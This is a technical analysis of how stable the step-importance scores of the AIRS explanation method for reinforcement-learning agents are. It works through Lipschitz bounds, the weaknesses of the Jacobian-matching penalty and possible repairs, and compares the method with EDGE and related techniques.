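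A much smaller lead is enough for the 50-step windows in the driving task. The gap between two separate windows closes with the smallest sum of squared changes when every score in the leading window falls by the same amount *u* and every score in the other rises by *u*. The squared changes add up to 100*u*², which must stay below 0.01, so *u* is less than 0.01 and a lead of 0.02 in the average score is safe. But averages over 50 steps probably also lie closer together than the scores of single steps.

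The stability of the ranking depends on the size of the lead relative to *L*, so a small *L* is not enough by itself. Dividing every score by 10, with *g* scaled up to match, lowers *L* from 2 to 0.2, but it also shrinks the leads by the same factor, so the ranking is no more stable.

Episode length also affects the guarantee. AIRS applies *θ* to each hidden vector separately, and a lemma by Tsuzuku and colleagues implies that an *L* valid for single hidden vectors is also valid for whole lists. But the distance between two lists grows with the number of steps. If two drives of 1,000 steps differ by 0.05 at every step, their lists are 0.05 × √1,000 = 1.58 apart, and the margin rule requires a lead of 4.47. In this case it is better to bound each step separately. Each score can move by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 is enough.

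The same growth makes it hard to choose *δ*. Yu and colleagues used 15-step episodes for their blockchain-mining agent. Two such episodes that differ by 0.05 at each step are 0.19 apart. A *δ* of 1 would include this pair and exclude the two drives, although both pairs differ by the same amount per step.

### When two drives count as similar

Time raises a harder problem. Consider three short drives in which the state is a single number, 1 while the car steers round a barrier and 0 otherwise:

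| Car | What happens | States |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Steers at step 3 and arrives | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Late | Waits for one step, then drives exactly like the punctual car | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Crashed | Fails to steer and hits the barrier at step 3 | 0, 0, 0 |

Most people would call the punctual and late drives nearly identical. The simplest way to compare drives is to pad the shorter ones with zeros until all have six steps, then compare them step by step. The late car differs from the punctual one at steps 3 and 4, so its distance from the punctual car is √2, or about 1.41. The crashed car differs only at step 3, so its distance is 1. By this measure, the crashed car is more similar to the punctual car than the late car is.

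Time alignment reverses the order of the two distances. A standard method, dynamic time warping, repeats steps in either sequence so that the two match as closely as possible. Repeating one of the punctual car's zeros turns its drive into the late car's, so the distance between them is 0. The crashed car has no 1 to match the punctual car's steering, so the distance between those two is still 1.

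This creates two new problems. First, a car that waits for 100 steps is also at distance 0 from the punctual car, although the two may well earn different rewards. Developers can limit how far the method may stretch a drive, but they have to choose the limit. Second, they must align the scores as well as the states. If they align only the states and compare the scores step by step, the constraint forces two drives at distance 0 to have identical lists of scores. The late car would then get its highest score at step 3, where it is still driving straight ahead.

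AIRS instead compares hidden vectors, and here the result depends on what the encoder remembers. Take a toy encoder whose hidden vector is one number, equal to the new state plus a fixed share of the previous hidden number. After padding, the distances from the punctual car are:

| How distance is measured | Late car | Crashed car |
|---|---|---|
| States, step by step | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| States, after time alignment | 0 | 1.00 |
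| Hidden numbers, encoder keeps 20% | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| Hidden numbers, encoder keeps 90% | 1.01 | 1.73 |

An encoder with a long memory still retains the steering several steps later, so the two cars that steered look alike again once both are past the barrier. An encoder with a short memory makes the crashed car look more similar. In AIRS, training determines how long the encoder's memory is, so a retrained model may treat different pairs of episodes as similar.

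Training can also satisfy the constraint without making the scores steadier. Suppose the encoder multiplies all its hidden vectors by 10, and *θ* divides its inputs by 10. Every score stays the same, but the hidden vectors are now ten times as far apart, so an *L* of 2 is enough where 20 was required before. Some pairs will also move further apart than *δ*, so the constraint no longer covers them.

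### From hidden vectors back to the recorded states

To guarantee anything about the recorded episodes, we therefore also need a limit on the encoder. Let *S* and *S*′ be the lists of states in two episodes, and suppose that *H* has Lipschitz constant *K*. The hidden vectors are then at most *K* · ‖*S* − *S*′‖ apart, and *θ* can multiply that distance by at most *L*:

‖*θ*(*H*(*S*)) − *θ*(*H*(*S*′))‖ ≤ *L* · *K* · ‖*S* − *S*′‖

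With *L* = 2 and *K* = 50, states 0.05 apart can produce hidden vectors 2.5 apart and scores 5 apart. The limit *δ* also corresponds to a smaller distance between states. If *δ* is 1, we can only be sure that the constraint applies when the states are less than 1/50 = 0.02 apart.

*K* can depend heavily on the length of the episode. Suppose that at each step the encoder multiplies any difference in its summary of the past by at most *a*, and then adds the difference in the new state. If the states of two episodes differ by at most *d* at every step, their hidden vectors after *T* steps differ by at most

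(1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*ᵀ⁻¹) · *d*

The newest state contributes the 1, the state before it contributes *a*, and so on back to the start. Luo and colleagues prove a general rule of this form for networks without loops, in which one multiplies the constants along each path from input to output and adds up the paths. The sum in brackets is the encoder's constant when distance means the largest difference at any one step. For the episode lengths that Yu and colleagues used, it is:

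| Task | Steps | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain mining | 15 | 7.9 | 15 | 16 |
| Network attack | 100 | 10 | 100 | 170 |
| Malware mutation | 500 | 10 | 500 | 14,400 |
| Driving | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 million |

The three encoders are about equally safe for mining, but for driving, safety depends on whether *a* is below 1. Suppose *L* = 2 and the states differ by at most 0.001 at each step. With *a* = 0.9, each score moves by at most 0.02, so a lead of 0.04 is enough to keep the top step first. With *a* = 1, a score can move by up to 2. With *a* = 1.01, it can move by up to about 4,200, a bound too large to guarantee anything useful.

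In the simplest recurrent network, *a* depends on the matrix that carries the summary from one step to the next. The network usually passes the result through the tanh function, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and so never increases the difference between two inputs. A matrix that only rotates or reflects the summary therefore keeps *a* at 1 or below. To lower *a* further, a developer has to make the encoder retain less information about earlier steps, and it may then fail to connect a crash at step 140 to the swerve at step 100 that caused it.

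These figures are upper limits, and the real changes may be far smaller. Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated such a limit for an ordinary image classifier, and it was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find in the network. When they trained a network to keep the limit low, the ratio was 1.4. A recurrent encoder over 1,000 steps multiplies many more constants than their classifier did, so its limit could be much looser.

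Replacing the recurrent network with a transformer wouldn't avoid the problem. Transformers use self-attention, which computes each step's output as a weighted mixture of all the steps. Luo and colleagues report that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The constant is finite within a limited region of inputs, but the known upper bounds on it grow with the length of the sequence.

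Even a tight limit on both networks would restrict how much the scores can change with the recorded states, not with the car's starting position. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* that robot dynamics are often not globally Lipschitz because impacts change the state abruptly. If one car clips a barrier that another just misses, their recorded states soon differ greatly, and the constraint permits very different scores.

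### Why it is hard to impose the constraint directly

A thousand recorded drives make 499,500 pairs, but hardly any of them may be closer than *δ*, because the obstacles are random and each drive has 1,000 states. Measuring both distances for each recorded pair and correcting the model whenever a pair breaks the limit may therefore not be enough. A model could pass every available test because no two drives were similar enough to compare.

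Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a sample-based measure of this kind for some data, and describe it as weaker than a search of the whole neighbourhood. A search can find unrecorded pairs that violate the constraint, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Each training step changes *H* and *θ*, so a pair that satisfied the constraint may then violate it, and other pairs may come within *δ* for the first time.

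Kobayashi (2022) met the same difficulty in *L2C2* when trying to make the policies of simulated robots smoother. Ideally, *L* would be small where a policy should be smooth and large where a small change in the state requires a very different action, but nobody can choose all these values in advance. Kobayashi also calls the strict version of the problem infeasible because computing a neural network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every network. The practical version samples states near each recorded one and penalises the average ratio of output change to input change. This average can be low even when one pair of states seriously violates the constraint. For example, if 99 pairs have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 101, the average is 2.

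A strict limit on *θ* alone is possible without knowing its exact Lipschitz constant. If each of its four layers stretches distances by at most 1.18, the whole network stretches them by less than 2 for every pair of hidden vectors, recorded or not. Such certified bounds may exclude many good models along with the unstable ones, and developers would still have to stop the encoder from spreading its hidden vectors apart. Yu and colleagues instead use a Jacobian penalty, which requires no pairs.

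## The Jacobian-matching penalty: what it enforces and what it leaves free

In a sum with fixed weights, the weights determine the gradient. A program can check for this property at a single episode. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned the property into a training penalty for their self-explaining networks, and Yu and colleagues adapted that penalty for AIRS. The penalty discourages some, but not all, models whose scores change sharply between similar episodes. It is zero for a model that gives every step the same score.

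### From fixed weights to a penalty

A model with one input *x*, one concept *h*(*x*) = *x*² and a fixed weight of 3 predicts 3*x*², which has a slope of 6*x*. This equals the weight times the concept's slope, 3 · 2*x*. If the weight instead varies with the input as *θ*(*x*) = 3 + *x*, the prediction becomes 3*x*² + *x*³. Its slope is 6*x* + 3*x*², but the weight times the concept's slope is only 6*x* + 2*x*². At *x* = 2 these are 24 and 20, and the difference of 4 comes entirely from the change in the weight.

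With several inputs and concepts, the prediction has a gradient ∇*f*(*x*), and the concepts have a Jacobian *J*ₕ(*x*) with one row per concept. If the weights were constants, the gradient would equal *θ*(*x*)ᵀ*J*ₕ(*x*). To compute this, multiply each row of the Jacobian by that concept's weight and add up the rows. The penalty is the distance between the true gradient and this one:

‖∇*f*(*x*) − *θ*(*x*)ᵀ*J*ₕ(*x*)‖

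Training adds *λ* times the penalty to the prediction error, so *λ* sets how much stability counts against accuracy.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola began with a stronger aim. For a model that works directly on the input, they wanted ∇*f*(*x*) to be close to *θ*(*x*₀) for every *x* in a neighbourhood of *x*₀. The model would then behave like a linear one there, with weights *θ*(*x*₀). For a model with concepts, the weights should equal the derivative of the prediction with respect to the concepts. They describe this condition as hard to enforce directly. One difficulty is that the derivative may not exist. In the lane example from the previous section, cars at −0.2 and 0.2 share a concept value of 0.2, but the model predicts −0.04 for one and 0.04 for the other, so the prediction isn't a function of the concept. The chain rule turns the condition into one about derivatives with respect to the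 input, which a program can compute, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the result a proxy.

This last step removes the comparison between nearby points. The original aim compares the gradient at *x* with the weights at a nearby point *x*₀, so it fails if the weights change much between the two. The penalty compares the gradient and weights at the same *x*, so it measures whether they match there, but the gradient may still change quickly from one point to the next.

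### How AIRS uses it

AIRS has the contribution network *g* in place of the concepts and the hidden vectors in place of the inputs:

‖∇*f*(*X*) − *θ*(*X*)ᵀ*J*(*X*)‖

Here *f*(*X*) is the predicted final reward for an episode with hidden vectors *X*, and *J* is the Jacobian of *g*, with one row for each step. The penalty has a similar purpose to Yu and colleagues' Lipschitz constraint, but it is a different condition because it contains neither *L* nor *δ*. They present it as a form of the constraint that is easier to compute.

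Each round of training has four stages:

1. The encoder *H* turns the recorded states into hidden vectors.
2. *θ* and *g* use these vectors to predict the final rewards.
3. The program averages the squared errors of the predictions and adds *λ* times the penalty.
4. It adjusts *H*, *θ* and *g* together to reduce the total.

Yu and colleagues run 50 rounds for blockchain mining, 100 for the network attacks and malware mutation, and 200 for driving. They compute the correlation filter only after training, so the penalty also applies to the half of the steps whose scores AIRS later sets to 0.

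The penalty has weight *λ* = 0.000001 in every reinforcement-learning task. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tried values up to 1 on handwritten digits, and they illustrate the penalty's benefit with a network trained at 0.0002. These values aren't directly comparable, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add the penalty to a classification error, while the reinforcement-learning method adds it to a squared error in reward.

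Even within AIRS, the effect of a given *λ* depends on the scale of the rewards. If a task's rewards are multiplied by 1,000, and *g* and the constant *b* grow to match, the squared errors grow a millionfold but the penalty grows only a thousandfold. The penalty then counts for a thousandth as much relative to accuracy. In one of the network layouts, the attacker earns 5,000 points for capturing the whole network, while the malware agent earns 1 for escaping detection. Unless a developer rescales the rewards first, the same *λ* gives the penalty much less influence in the network task.

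### The cost of differentiating a gradient

Backpropagation, the usual way to compute a neural network's gradients, starts from one output and works backwards to find its derivatives with respect to all the inputs. The predicted reward is a single output, so its gradient takes one backward pass. But *g* has one output for each step of the episode. A reply in *How to Penalize Norm of End-to-End Jacobian*, a discussion on the forum of the software library PyTorch, says that one way to get a full Jacobian is to make a separate pass for each output. A 1,000-step drive would then need 1,000 passes.

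The penalty can avoid this because it only needs the weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. That sum is the gradient of *θ*(*x*₁) · *g*(*x*₁) + … + *θ*(*x*ₙ) · *g*(*x*ₙ) with the scores held constant, and computing it takes one pass.

Training must differentiate the penalty with respect to every weight in the networks, and the penalty already contains a gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace this technique to Drucker and Le Cun, who introduced it in 1992 as "double backpropagation". The program has to keep the first backward pass in memory and then work backwards through it too. AIRS limits the extra work by taking the gradient with respect to the hidden vectors, so only the small networks *θ* and *g* need the double calculation, not the recurrent encoder. AIRS takes about as long to train as similar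 models without the penalty.

Ross and Doshi-Velez used double backpropagation to make image classifiers harder to fool. Their penalty pushes the gradient of the prediction error towards zero, so that a small change to an image has little effect on the error. Applied to AIRS, this could discourage the model from predicting sharp changes in reward even where they are correct. The driving agent earns 20 points for arriving without a violation and loses 1 point for each violation, so clipping a single barrier lowers the reward by 21 points. The Jacobian-matching penalty allows the predicted reward to change that sharply, as long as the change comes from *g* and not from the scores.

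### There is no teacher to match

"Jacobian matching" can also refer to a technique used in distillation, which trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that distillation is usually meant to help a small network reach the accuracy of a larger one. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for differences between the student's Jacobian and the teacher's. The teacher's Jacobian stays fixed during training, and the student is penalised for being flat where the teacher is steep.

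In AIRS, both sides of the comparison come from the explanation model, and training can change either one to make them agree. The agent's own network can't be the teacher network because AIRS treats it as a black box. A low penalty therefore shows only that the scores agree with the explanation model's slopes, which may not describe the agent correctly. The penalty also doesn't prevent the scores from becoming completely flat.

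### What remains after the subtraction

The product rule shows exactly what the penalty measures. For the 2018 model it gives

∇*f*(*x*) = *θ*(*x*)ᵀ*J*ₕ(*x*) + *h*(*x*)ᵀ*J*_θ(*x*)

where *J*_θ is the Jacobian of the weights. Subtracting the first term leaves the second, so the penalty is the length of *h*(*x*)ᵀ*J*_θ(*x*). To compute this, multiply the gradient of each weight by the value of its concept, then add up the results. In the example with *h*(*x*) = *x*² and *θ*(*x*) = 3 + *x*, the weight has a slope of 1 and the concept at *x* = 2 has a value of 4, which gives the difference of 4 found earlier.

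In AIRS, each score depends only on the hidden vector of its own step, so step *t* contributes *g*(*x*ₜ)∇*θ*(*x*ₜ). With Euclidean distance, the whole penalty is

√( *g*(*x*₁)²‖∇*θ*(*x*₁)‖² + … + *g*(*x*ₙ)²‖∇*θ*(*x*ₙ)‖² )

None of these squares can be negative, so steep scores at different steps can't cancel each other out. A small total therefore means every term is small.

The penalty therefore distinguishes between some models that predict equally well, such as the two invented models from earlier in the report. Model 1 gives the approach to the barrier a score of 2 in both episodes. In Model 2, the score rises from 2 in episode A to 8 in episode B, while *g* falls from 10 to 2.5 to keep the product at 20. If the hidden vector for that step moves by 0.05 between the episodes and the score rises evenly, *θ* has a slope of 6/0.05 = 120. At points in between, Model 2's contribution to the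 penalty is 120 times *g*, or between 300 and 1,200, compared with close to 0 for Model 1.

More generally, multiplying *θ* by a function *c* and dividing *g* by it changes step *t*'s contribution from *g*∇*θ* to

*g*∇*θ* + *θg* · ∇*c*/*c*

If *c* is the same everywhere, its gradient is zero and the penalty doesn't change. If *c* varies, the penalty usually rises.

With *λ* = 0.000001, however, a penalty of 1,200 adds only 0.0012 to the training loss. Increasing the error in one predicted reward from 1 to 1.0006 would add the same amount. Such a small penalty could still determine whether training favors Model 1 or Model 2, since their reward errors are equal. But training starts from random weights and stops after a fixed number of rounds, and most of the adjustments in that time will go toward reducing the reward error. Training may stop long before the penalty has had much effect.

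The formula also allows *θ* to be steeper where *g*(*x*ₜ) is closer to zero. If the penalty is at most *P*, the slope of *θ* at step *t* is at most *P*/|*g*(*x*ₜ)|. The table shows this limit for *P* = 3, and how much the score could change if the hidden vector moved by 0.05 and *g* stayed the same.

| *g* at this step | Steepest slope of *θ* | Largest change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
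| 1 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 150 |

AIRS ranks the steps by |*θ*| without using *g*, so a step that barely affects the prediction can be ranked most important in one episode and least important in a similar one, with little effect on the penalty.

Training computes the penalty only at the hidden vectors of recorded episodes. The score could be flat around the hidden vectors of episodes A and B but rise from 2 to 8 between them. If no recorded episode lies where the score rises, the rise doesn't affect the penalty. A ReLU network can easily represent this shape because its slope can change abruptly.

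Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) make a related criticism of the 2018 method in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. They say that it optimises stability only indirectly and assumes a good explanation is close to the straight-line approximation given by the gradient. With such an approximation, the size of the region it describes can't be adjusted. For a wavy function, the approximations at two nearby points can be completely different, and each may be inaccurate even a short distance away.

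### Every step can have the same score

Take any trained AIRS model. Replace its importance network with one that always outputs 1, and replace *g*(*x*) with the product *θ*(*x*) · *g*(*x*). Each step still contributes the same amount, so every predicted reward stays the same. Applied to Model 1, this gives:

| Step | Original model | Model with constant scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nears the barrier | 2 × 10 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
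| Steers round it | 5 × 8 = 40 | 1 × 40 = 40 |
| Returns to its lane | 1 × 20 = 20 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| Predicted reward | 280 | 280 |

A model that gives every step the same constant importance score has a penalty of exactly 0, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Its explanations are worthless, however, because all the steps tie for most important. In the driving task, every 50-step window has the same average score, so the window selected depends on how the program breaks ties.

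If *g* is flexible enough to represent these products, a model with constant scores achieves the lowest possible training loss, because its reward error is as low as any other model's and its penalty can't go lower. This is true for every positive *λ*, and a smaller *λ* only weakens the pressure towards constant scores. The steps that AIRS selected affected the agent's reward more than randomly chosen steps did, so Yu and colleagues' models probably hadn't reached constant scores. Their tiny *λ*, the limited number of training rounds and the small size of *g* may all have helped prevent this.

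Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's design offers more protection. For data in tables, they set *h*(*x*) = *x*, so the concepts are the inputs themselves and can't take over the weights' role. A model with constant weights is then an ordinary linear regression, which will usually predict less accurately if the data aren't linear. When they do train the concepts, they give *θ* the larger network. For small colour photographs, *θ* has five convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, followed by three ordinary layers, while the concept network has two convolutional layers and one ordinary layer. In AIRS, by contrast, *θ* and *g* have layers of the same sizes in every task, so *g* has about as much capacity to absorb the scores as *θ* has to represent them.

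Their explanations would also remain informative if the weights were constant. Unlike those of AIRS, they include the concepts' values, so two images with the same weights can still have different explanations.

### Larger hidden vectors reduce the penalty

The trick from the previous section, in which *H* multiplies every hidden vector by 10 and the later networks divide their inputs by 10, also lowers the penalty. The slope of *θ* falls to a tenth and the outputs of *g* don't change, so the penalty falls to a tenth.

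Training can therefore reduce the penalty without making any explanation more stable. Some recurrent networks keep every number in the hidden vector between −1 and 1, which limits this effect but doesn't prevent it. Numbers that start near 0.01 can still grow about a hundredfold.

The 2018 penalty doesn't have this weakness because it takes gradients with respect to the input image, whose scale training can't change. Because of the weakness, two AIRS models with different encoders may have very different penalties but equally stable scores. To compare their stability, a developer has to change the recorded states and measure how the scores change.

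### Concepts can exchange weight

The 2018 penalty has a weakness of its own. Its residual is a sum over concepts, and the terms of that sum can cancel. Suppose two concepts are identical, *h*₁(*x*) = *h*₂(*x*) = *x*, and their weights are 2 + *s*(*x*) and 2 − *s*(*x*), where *s* is any smooth function. The model predicts

(2 + *s*(*x*)) · *x* + (2 − *s*(*x*)) · *x* = 4*x*

The true gradient and the weighted sum of the concepts' gradients are both 4, so the penalty is 0 for every *s*. If *s* changes from 1 to −1 over a very short distance, the weights shift from (3, 1) to (1, 3), and the other concept becomes the more important one in the explanation.

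Concepts that a network learns often overlap. Hussain, Hoenes, Bardarov and a fourth student rebuilt the 2018 model, and *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post on their project, reports that a single concept could mix several features, such as the thickness and roundness of a digit.

Weights can also change abruptly even when concepts don't overlap. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) uses the 2018 penalty for time series and describes the version in which *h*(*x*) = *x*. For a two-dimensional input *x*, let the prediction be its distance from the origin, *f*(*x*) = ‖*x*‖, and let the weights be *θ*(*x*) = *x*/‖*x*‖. The model has the required form, since *θ*(*x*) · *x* = ‖*x*‖. The Jacobian of *h* is the identity, so the penalty compares the gradient of *f* directly with the weights. Both equal *x*/‖*x*‖, so the penalty is 0 everywhere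 except at the origin, where the gradient isn't defined.

The inputs (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) both give a prediction of 0.01, but the weights are (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. The inputs are 0.014 apart and the weights are 1.41 apart, a ratio of 100. The model still satisfies the "locally difference-bounded" condition away from the origin, because that condition lets *L* grow as the input approaches the origin.

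One might hope that this happens only near the origin, but it doesn't. Consider

*f*(*x*) = (*x*₁¹⁰⁰⁰ + *x*₂¹⁰⁰⁰)^(1/1000)

For positive inputs, this function is almost exactly the larger of the two inputs. If the weights are the function's gradient, the penalty is again 0. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) both give a prediction of 1.01, but their weights are about (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

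Both examples work because doubling the input doubles the prediction. By Euler's theorem, any smooth function with this property equals the sum of each input times the function's slope in that input, so using its gradient as the weights gives zero penalty. Conversely, when *h*(*x*) = *x*, zero penalty everywhere means the prediction is linear along each straight line out from the origin. The penalty does not constrain how the weights change from one line to the next.

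Both examples fail to meet Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's original aim. For the distance function, testing this means comparing the gradient at (0, 0.01), which is (0, 1), with the weights at (0.01, 0), which are (1, 0). They differ by 1.41, whereas the penalty is 0.

The AIRS penalty is the stricter of the two in this respect because it takes the gradient with respect to each step's hidden vector separately, which prevents this kind of cancellation. If the penalty is zero for all possible hidden vectors, *θ* is flat wherever *g* isn't 0.

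### Possible repairs

No single change fixes all of these weaknesses.

| Change | Constant scores | Enlarged hidden vectors | Cancelling weights | Steep scores where *g* or *h* is near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the concepts reconstruct the input | Less likely | Still possible | Still possible | Still possible |
| Make *g* much simpler than *θ* | Less likely | Still possible | No effect | Still possible |
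| Fix the scale of the hidden vectors | Still possible | Prevented | No effect | Still possible |
| Take the gradient with respect to the states | Still possible | Prevented | Newly possible in AIRS | Still possible |
| Penalise the Jacobian of *θ* directly | Still possible | Still possible | Discouraged | Discouraged |

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola already use the first of these. A second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input from the concepts, and training penalises the difference between the two. A concept that contains only the final answer, such as "this is a seven", isn't enough to redraw a particular seven. The penalty therefore makes it harder for the concepts to determine the whole prediction while the weights stay constant, although a concept network could in principle learn concepts that do this and also allow the input to be rebuilt.

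AIRS can't simply copy this, because its *g* outputs one number per step, and no decoder could rebuild a car's steering, speed and surroundings from that. A decoder could use the hidden vector instead, but that would constrain only the encoder, and *g* could still absorb the scores. A more direct solution is to simplify *g*, either by giving it a single layer or by replacing it with a fixed summary of the state, such as the PCA value from Yu and colleagues' first model. Constant scores would then usually predict the reward badly. However, a fixed summary such as the PCA value may lose information that the prediction needs.

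The 2018 model also has a sparsity term, which keeps most concepts inactive for any input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola include it to make the concepts distinct, but it can weaken the stability penalty. The penalty multiplies the gradient of each weight by the value of its concept, so the weight of an inactive concept can change without being penalized. *C-SENN* (2022), a later version of the self-explaining network, keeps the penalty and states that it makes the weights robust to small changes in the concepts. The product rule supports this only for active concepts whose terms don't cancel.

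*Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student reimplementation of the 2018 model, points out that sparsity doesn't guarantee distinct concepts either. It replaces the concept network with a β-VAE, a network trained to make its outputs vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The concepts became easier to read but still overlapped.

A similar requirement on AIRS's hidden vectors would fix their scale, so the encoder could no longer reduce the penalty by multiplying every vector by 10. Scaling each hidden vector to length 1 would be simpler and have the same effect. But vectors of length 1 can still be up to 2 apart, so an encoder could place two similar episodes far from each other, and their scores could then differ without *θ* being steep.

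Taking the gradient with respect to the recorded states solves that problem, because the calculation then includes the encoder. Training also requires more computation, since double backpropagation must run through up to 1,000 recurrent steps. This change also introduces the cancellation problem to AIRS, because one state affects the hidden vectors of all later steps and those steps' contributions to the penalty are no longer separate. Suppose *g* is 10 at steps 2 and 3, and moving the car five centimetres raises the score of step 2 by 0.4 and lowers that of step 3 by 0.4. The two changes cancel in the penalty as they do in the predicted reward, so the most important step may change without any penalty.

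Penalising ∇*θ* directly removes the factor *g*, so scores can't be steep just because *g* is small. In the 2018 model, penalising the whole Jacobian of the weights also stops them from cancelling. For the distance function, this penalty would be 100 at (0.01, 0) instead of 0. However, training could reduce the new penalty by dividing all the scores by 10 and multiplying *g* by 10, which wouldn't reduce the original one. Making each episode's scores add up to 1 would rule this out, but would still allow constant scores, since 1,000 scores of 0.001 add up to 1.

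AIRS could instead keep its penalty and rank the steps by |*θ* · *g*|, the size of their contribution to the predicted reward. The students make the same point about the 2018 model, where only the product of weight and concept shows how much a concept contributed. The scores in AIRS would then be in points of reward, and rescaling *θ* against *g* would no longer affect them. But the penalty limits only the part of a contribution's slope that comes from *θ*. The part that comes from *g* is unlimited, so the new ranking might be more meaningful but less stable.

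All of these penalties still apply only at recorded points. Plumb and colleagues instead sample points from a neighbourhood around each training example. In one version of their method, training penalises the change in the model's output across the sample. In the other, it fits a straight-line approximation to the sampled outputs and penalises the approximation's errors. The size of the neighbourhood is an explicit choice, much like *δ* in the Lipschitz constraint. Fitting the line can take too much computation for models with many inputs, so they also tried a version that changes one randomly chosen input at a time.

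In AIRS, the first version would sample hidden vectors near each recorded one and penalise the change in *θ*. This could detect a score that is flat at both recorded episodes but steep between them, provided a sample lands past the steep part. A developer would still need to fix the scale of the hidden vectors, because if the encoder spread similar episodes ten times as far apart, fewer of them would fall within a radius of 0.05.

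The developer must also choose *λ*. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained classifiers with a range of values and kept the value whose classifier best withstood attacks while remaining at least 97% as accurate on normal images. The developer could choose *λ* the same way in AIRS, which uses a fixed value, by testing for stability instead of resistance to attacks. But a model with constant scores would pass that test perfectly and predict the reward as well as any other, so the developer would also have to test whether the highest-scoring steps affect the agent's reward.

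## Other ways to steady the scores: shared weights, added noise, certified bounds and smoother policies

EDGE, the main rival to AIRS, removes input instability completely by giving every episode the same importance scores. Most other methods let the scores vary but try to limit the variation with random noise, a different way of training, or a calculated bound. Robotics researchers have also smoothed the agent's policy, which changes what is being explained.

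### One set of weights for every episode

Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *EDGE*, start from recorded episodes and final rewards, as Yu and colleagues do, but also use the agent's actions. A recurrent network turns each step's state and action into a list of numbers, the step embedding. A small second network turns the last step's embedding into an episode embedding, which summarises the whole run. A Gaussian process converts the embeddings into one number *f*ₜ per step, and the predicted final reward is

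*r* = *w*₁ · *f*₁ + … + *w*ₙ · *f*ₙ

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel defines the similarity. In EDGE, two embeddings that are a distance *d* apart after rescaling by learned factors have a correlation of e^(−*d*²/2). This is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 3. EDGE adds two such processes, one that compares individual steps and one that compares whole episodes.

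Each time step has a fixed weight that is the same for every episode, as in the PCA model that Yu and colleagues rejected. The scores therefore have a Lipschitz constant of 0, so changing an episode can't change its scores. But, as in the PCA model, the scores can't adjust when a barrier appears at a different step. Retraining with another seed can also still produce different weights.

Shared scores make most sense when episodes follow a similar timetable. Guo and colleagues looked for the 30 steps that were most often critical in 2,000 games the agent had won, then forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points, compared with 30 for the best rival explanation method. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, it fell by 35 points, compared with 34. The timetable found by EDGE therefore carried over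 well to new games of Pong, but had little advantage in the other game. (The comparison doesn't include 30 randomly chosen steps.)

The part of the Gaussian process that compares episodes may make the weights less stable across seeds. It depends only on the episode embedding, so it has the same value *v* at every step of a run and adds *v* times the sum of the weights to the prediction. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same sum, so this part adds the same amount for both. According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the episode correlations in Pong and Kick-And-Defend separated wins from losses. If this part can predict the result by itself, the data hardly determine which steps get the large weights, and a retrained model might give them to different steps.

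For a more specific explanation, Guo and colleagues suggest taking the steps with the largest weights and adding other steps from the same episode that correlate strongly with them. This brings back some input instability. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, a step joins the explanation when its correlation rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

### Weights that depend on the episode

The supplement also describes EDGE_x, which replaces the constant weights with the output of a small network. For each step, the program adds up all the numbers in the step embedding and the episode embedding. The network takes the resulting list *z*, with one number per step, and outputs the weights *W*(*z*) for all the steps at once. Training adds the penalty

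‖*W*(*z*) − *W*(*z* + *ε*)‖₁

where *ε* is random noise and the bars add up the absolute changes in the weights. If the noise changes the weights from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), the penalty is 0.4.

Guo and colleagues took the idea of a stability penalty from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola but concluded that they couldn't reuse the pair's 2018 formula, which needs the Jacobian of the values that the weights multiply. Their reason is that a Gaussian process supplies those values in EDGE_x and is non-parametric, meaning that its form depends on the training data rather than on a fixed set of parameters.

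The obstacle seems practical rather than absolute. EDGE approximates the process with a limited number of reference points. The average prediction is a weighted sum of kernel values at those points, so it has a derivative everywhere. But when EDGE predicts wins and losses, it trains on random samples from the process, and each sample is a different function with its own Jacobian. The noise penalty avoids this problem because it involves only the weight network.

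Guo and colleagues use EDGE_x only for predicting wins and losses. They write that, for numerical rewards, varying weights would make an exact calculation in their training method much more complicated or even intractable. To apply the published version of EDGE_x to the driving agent, a developer would have to replace the final reward with a category such as "arrived safely".

The penalty is zero if the network gives every episode the same weights, in which case the method is the same as EDGE. Unlike constant scores in AIRS, these weights can still rank the steps, because the network has a separate output for each one.

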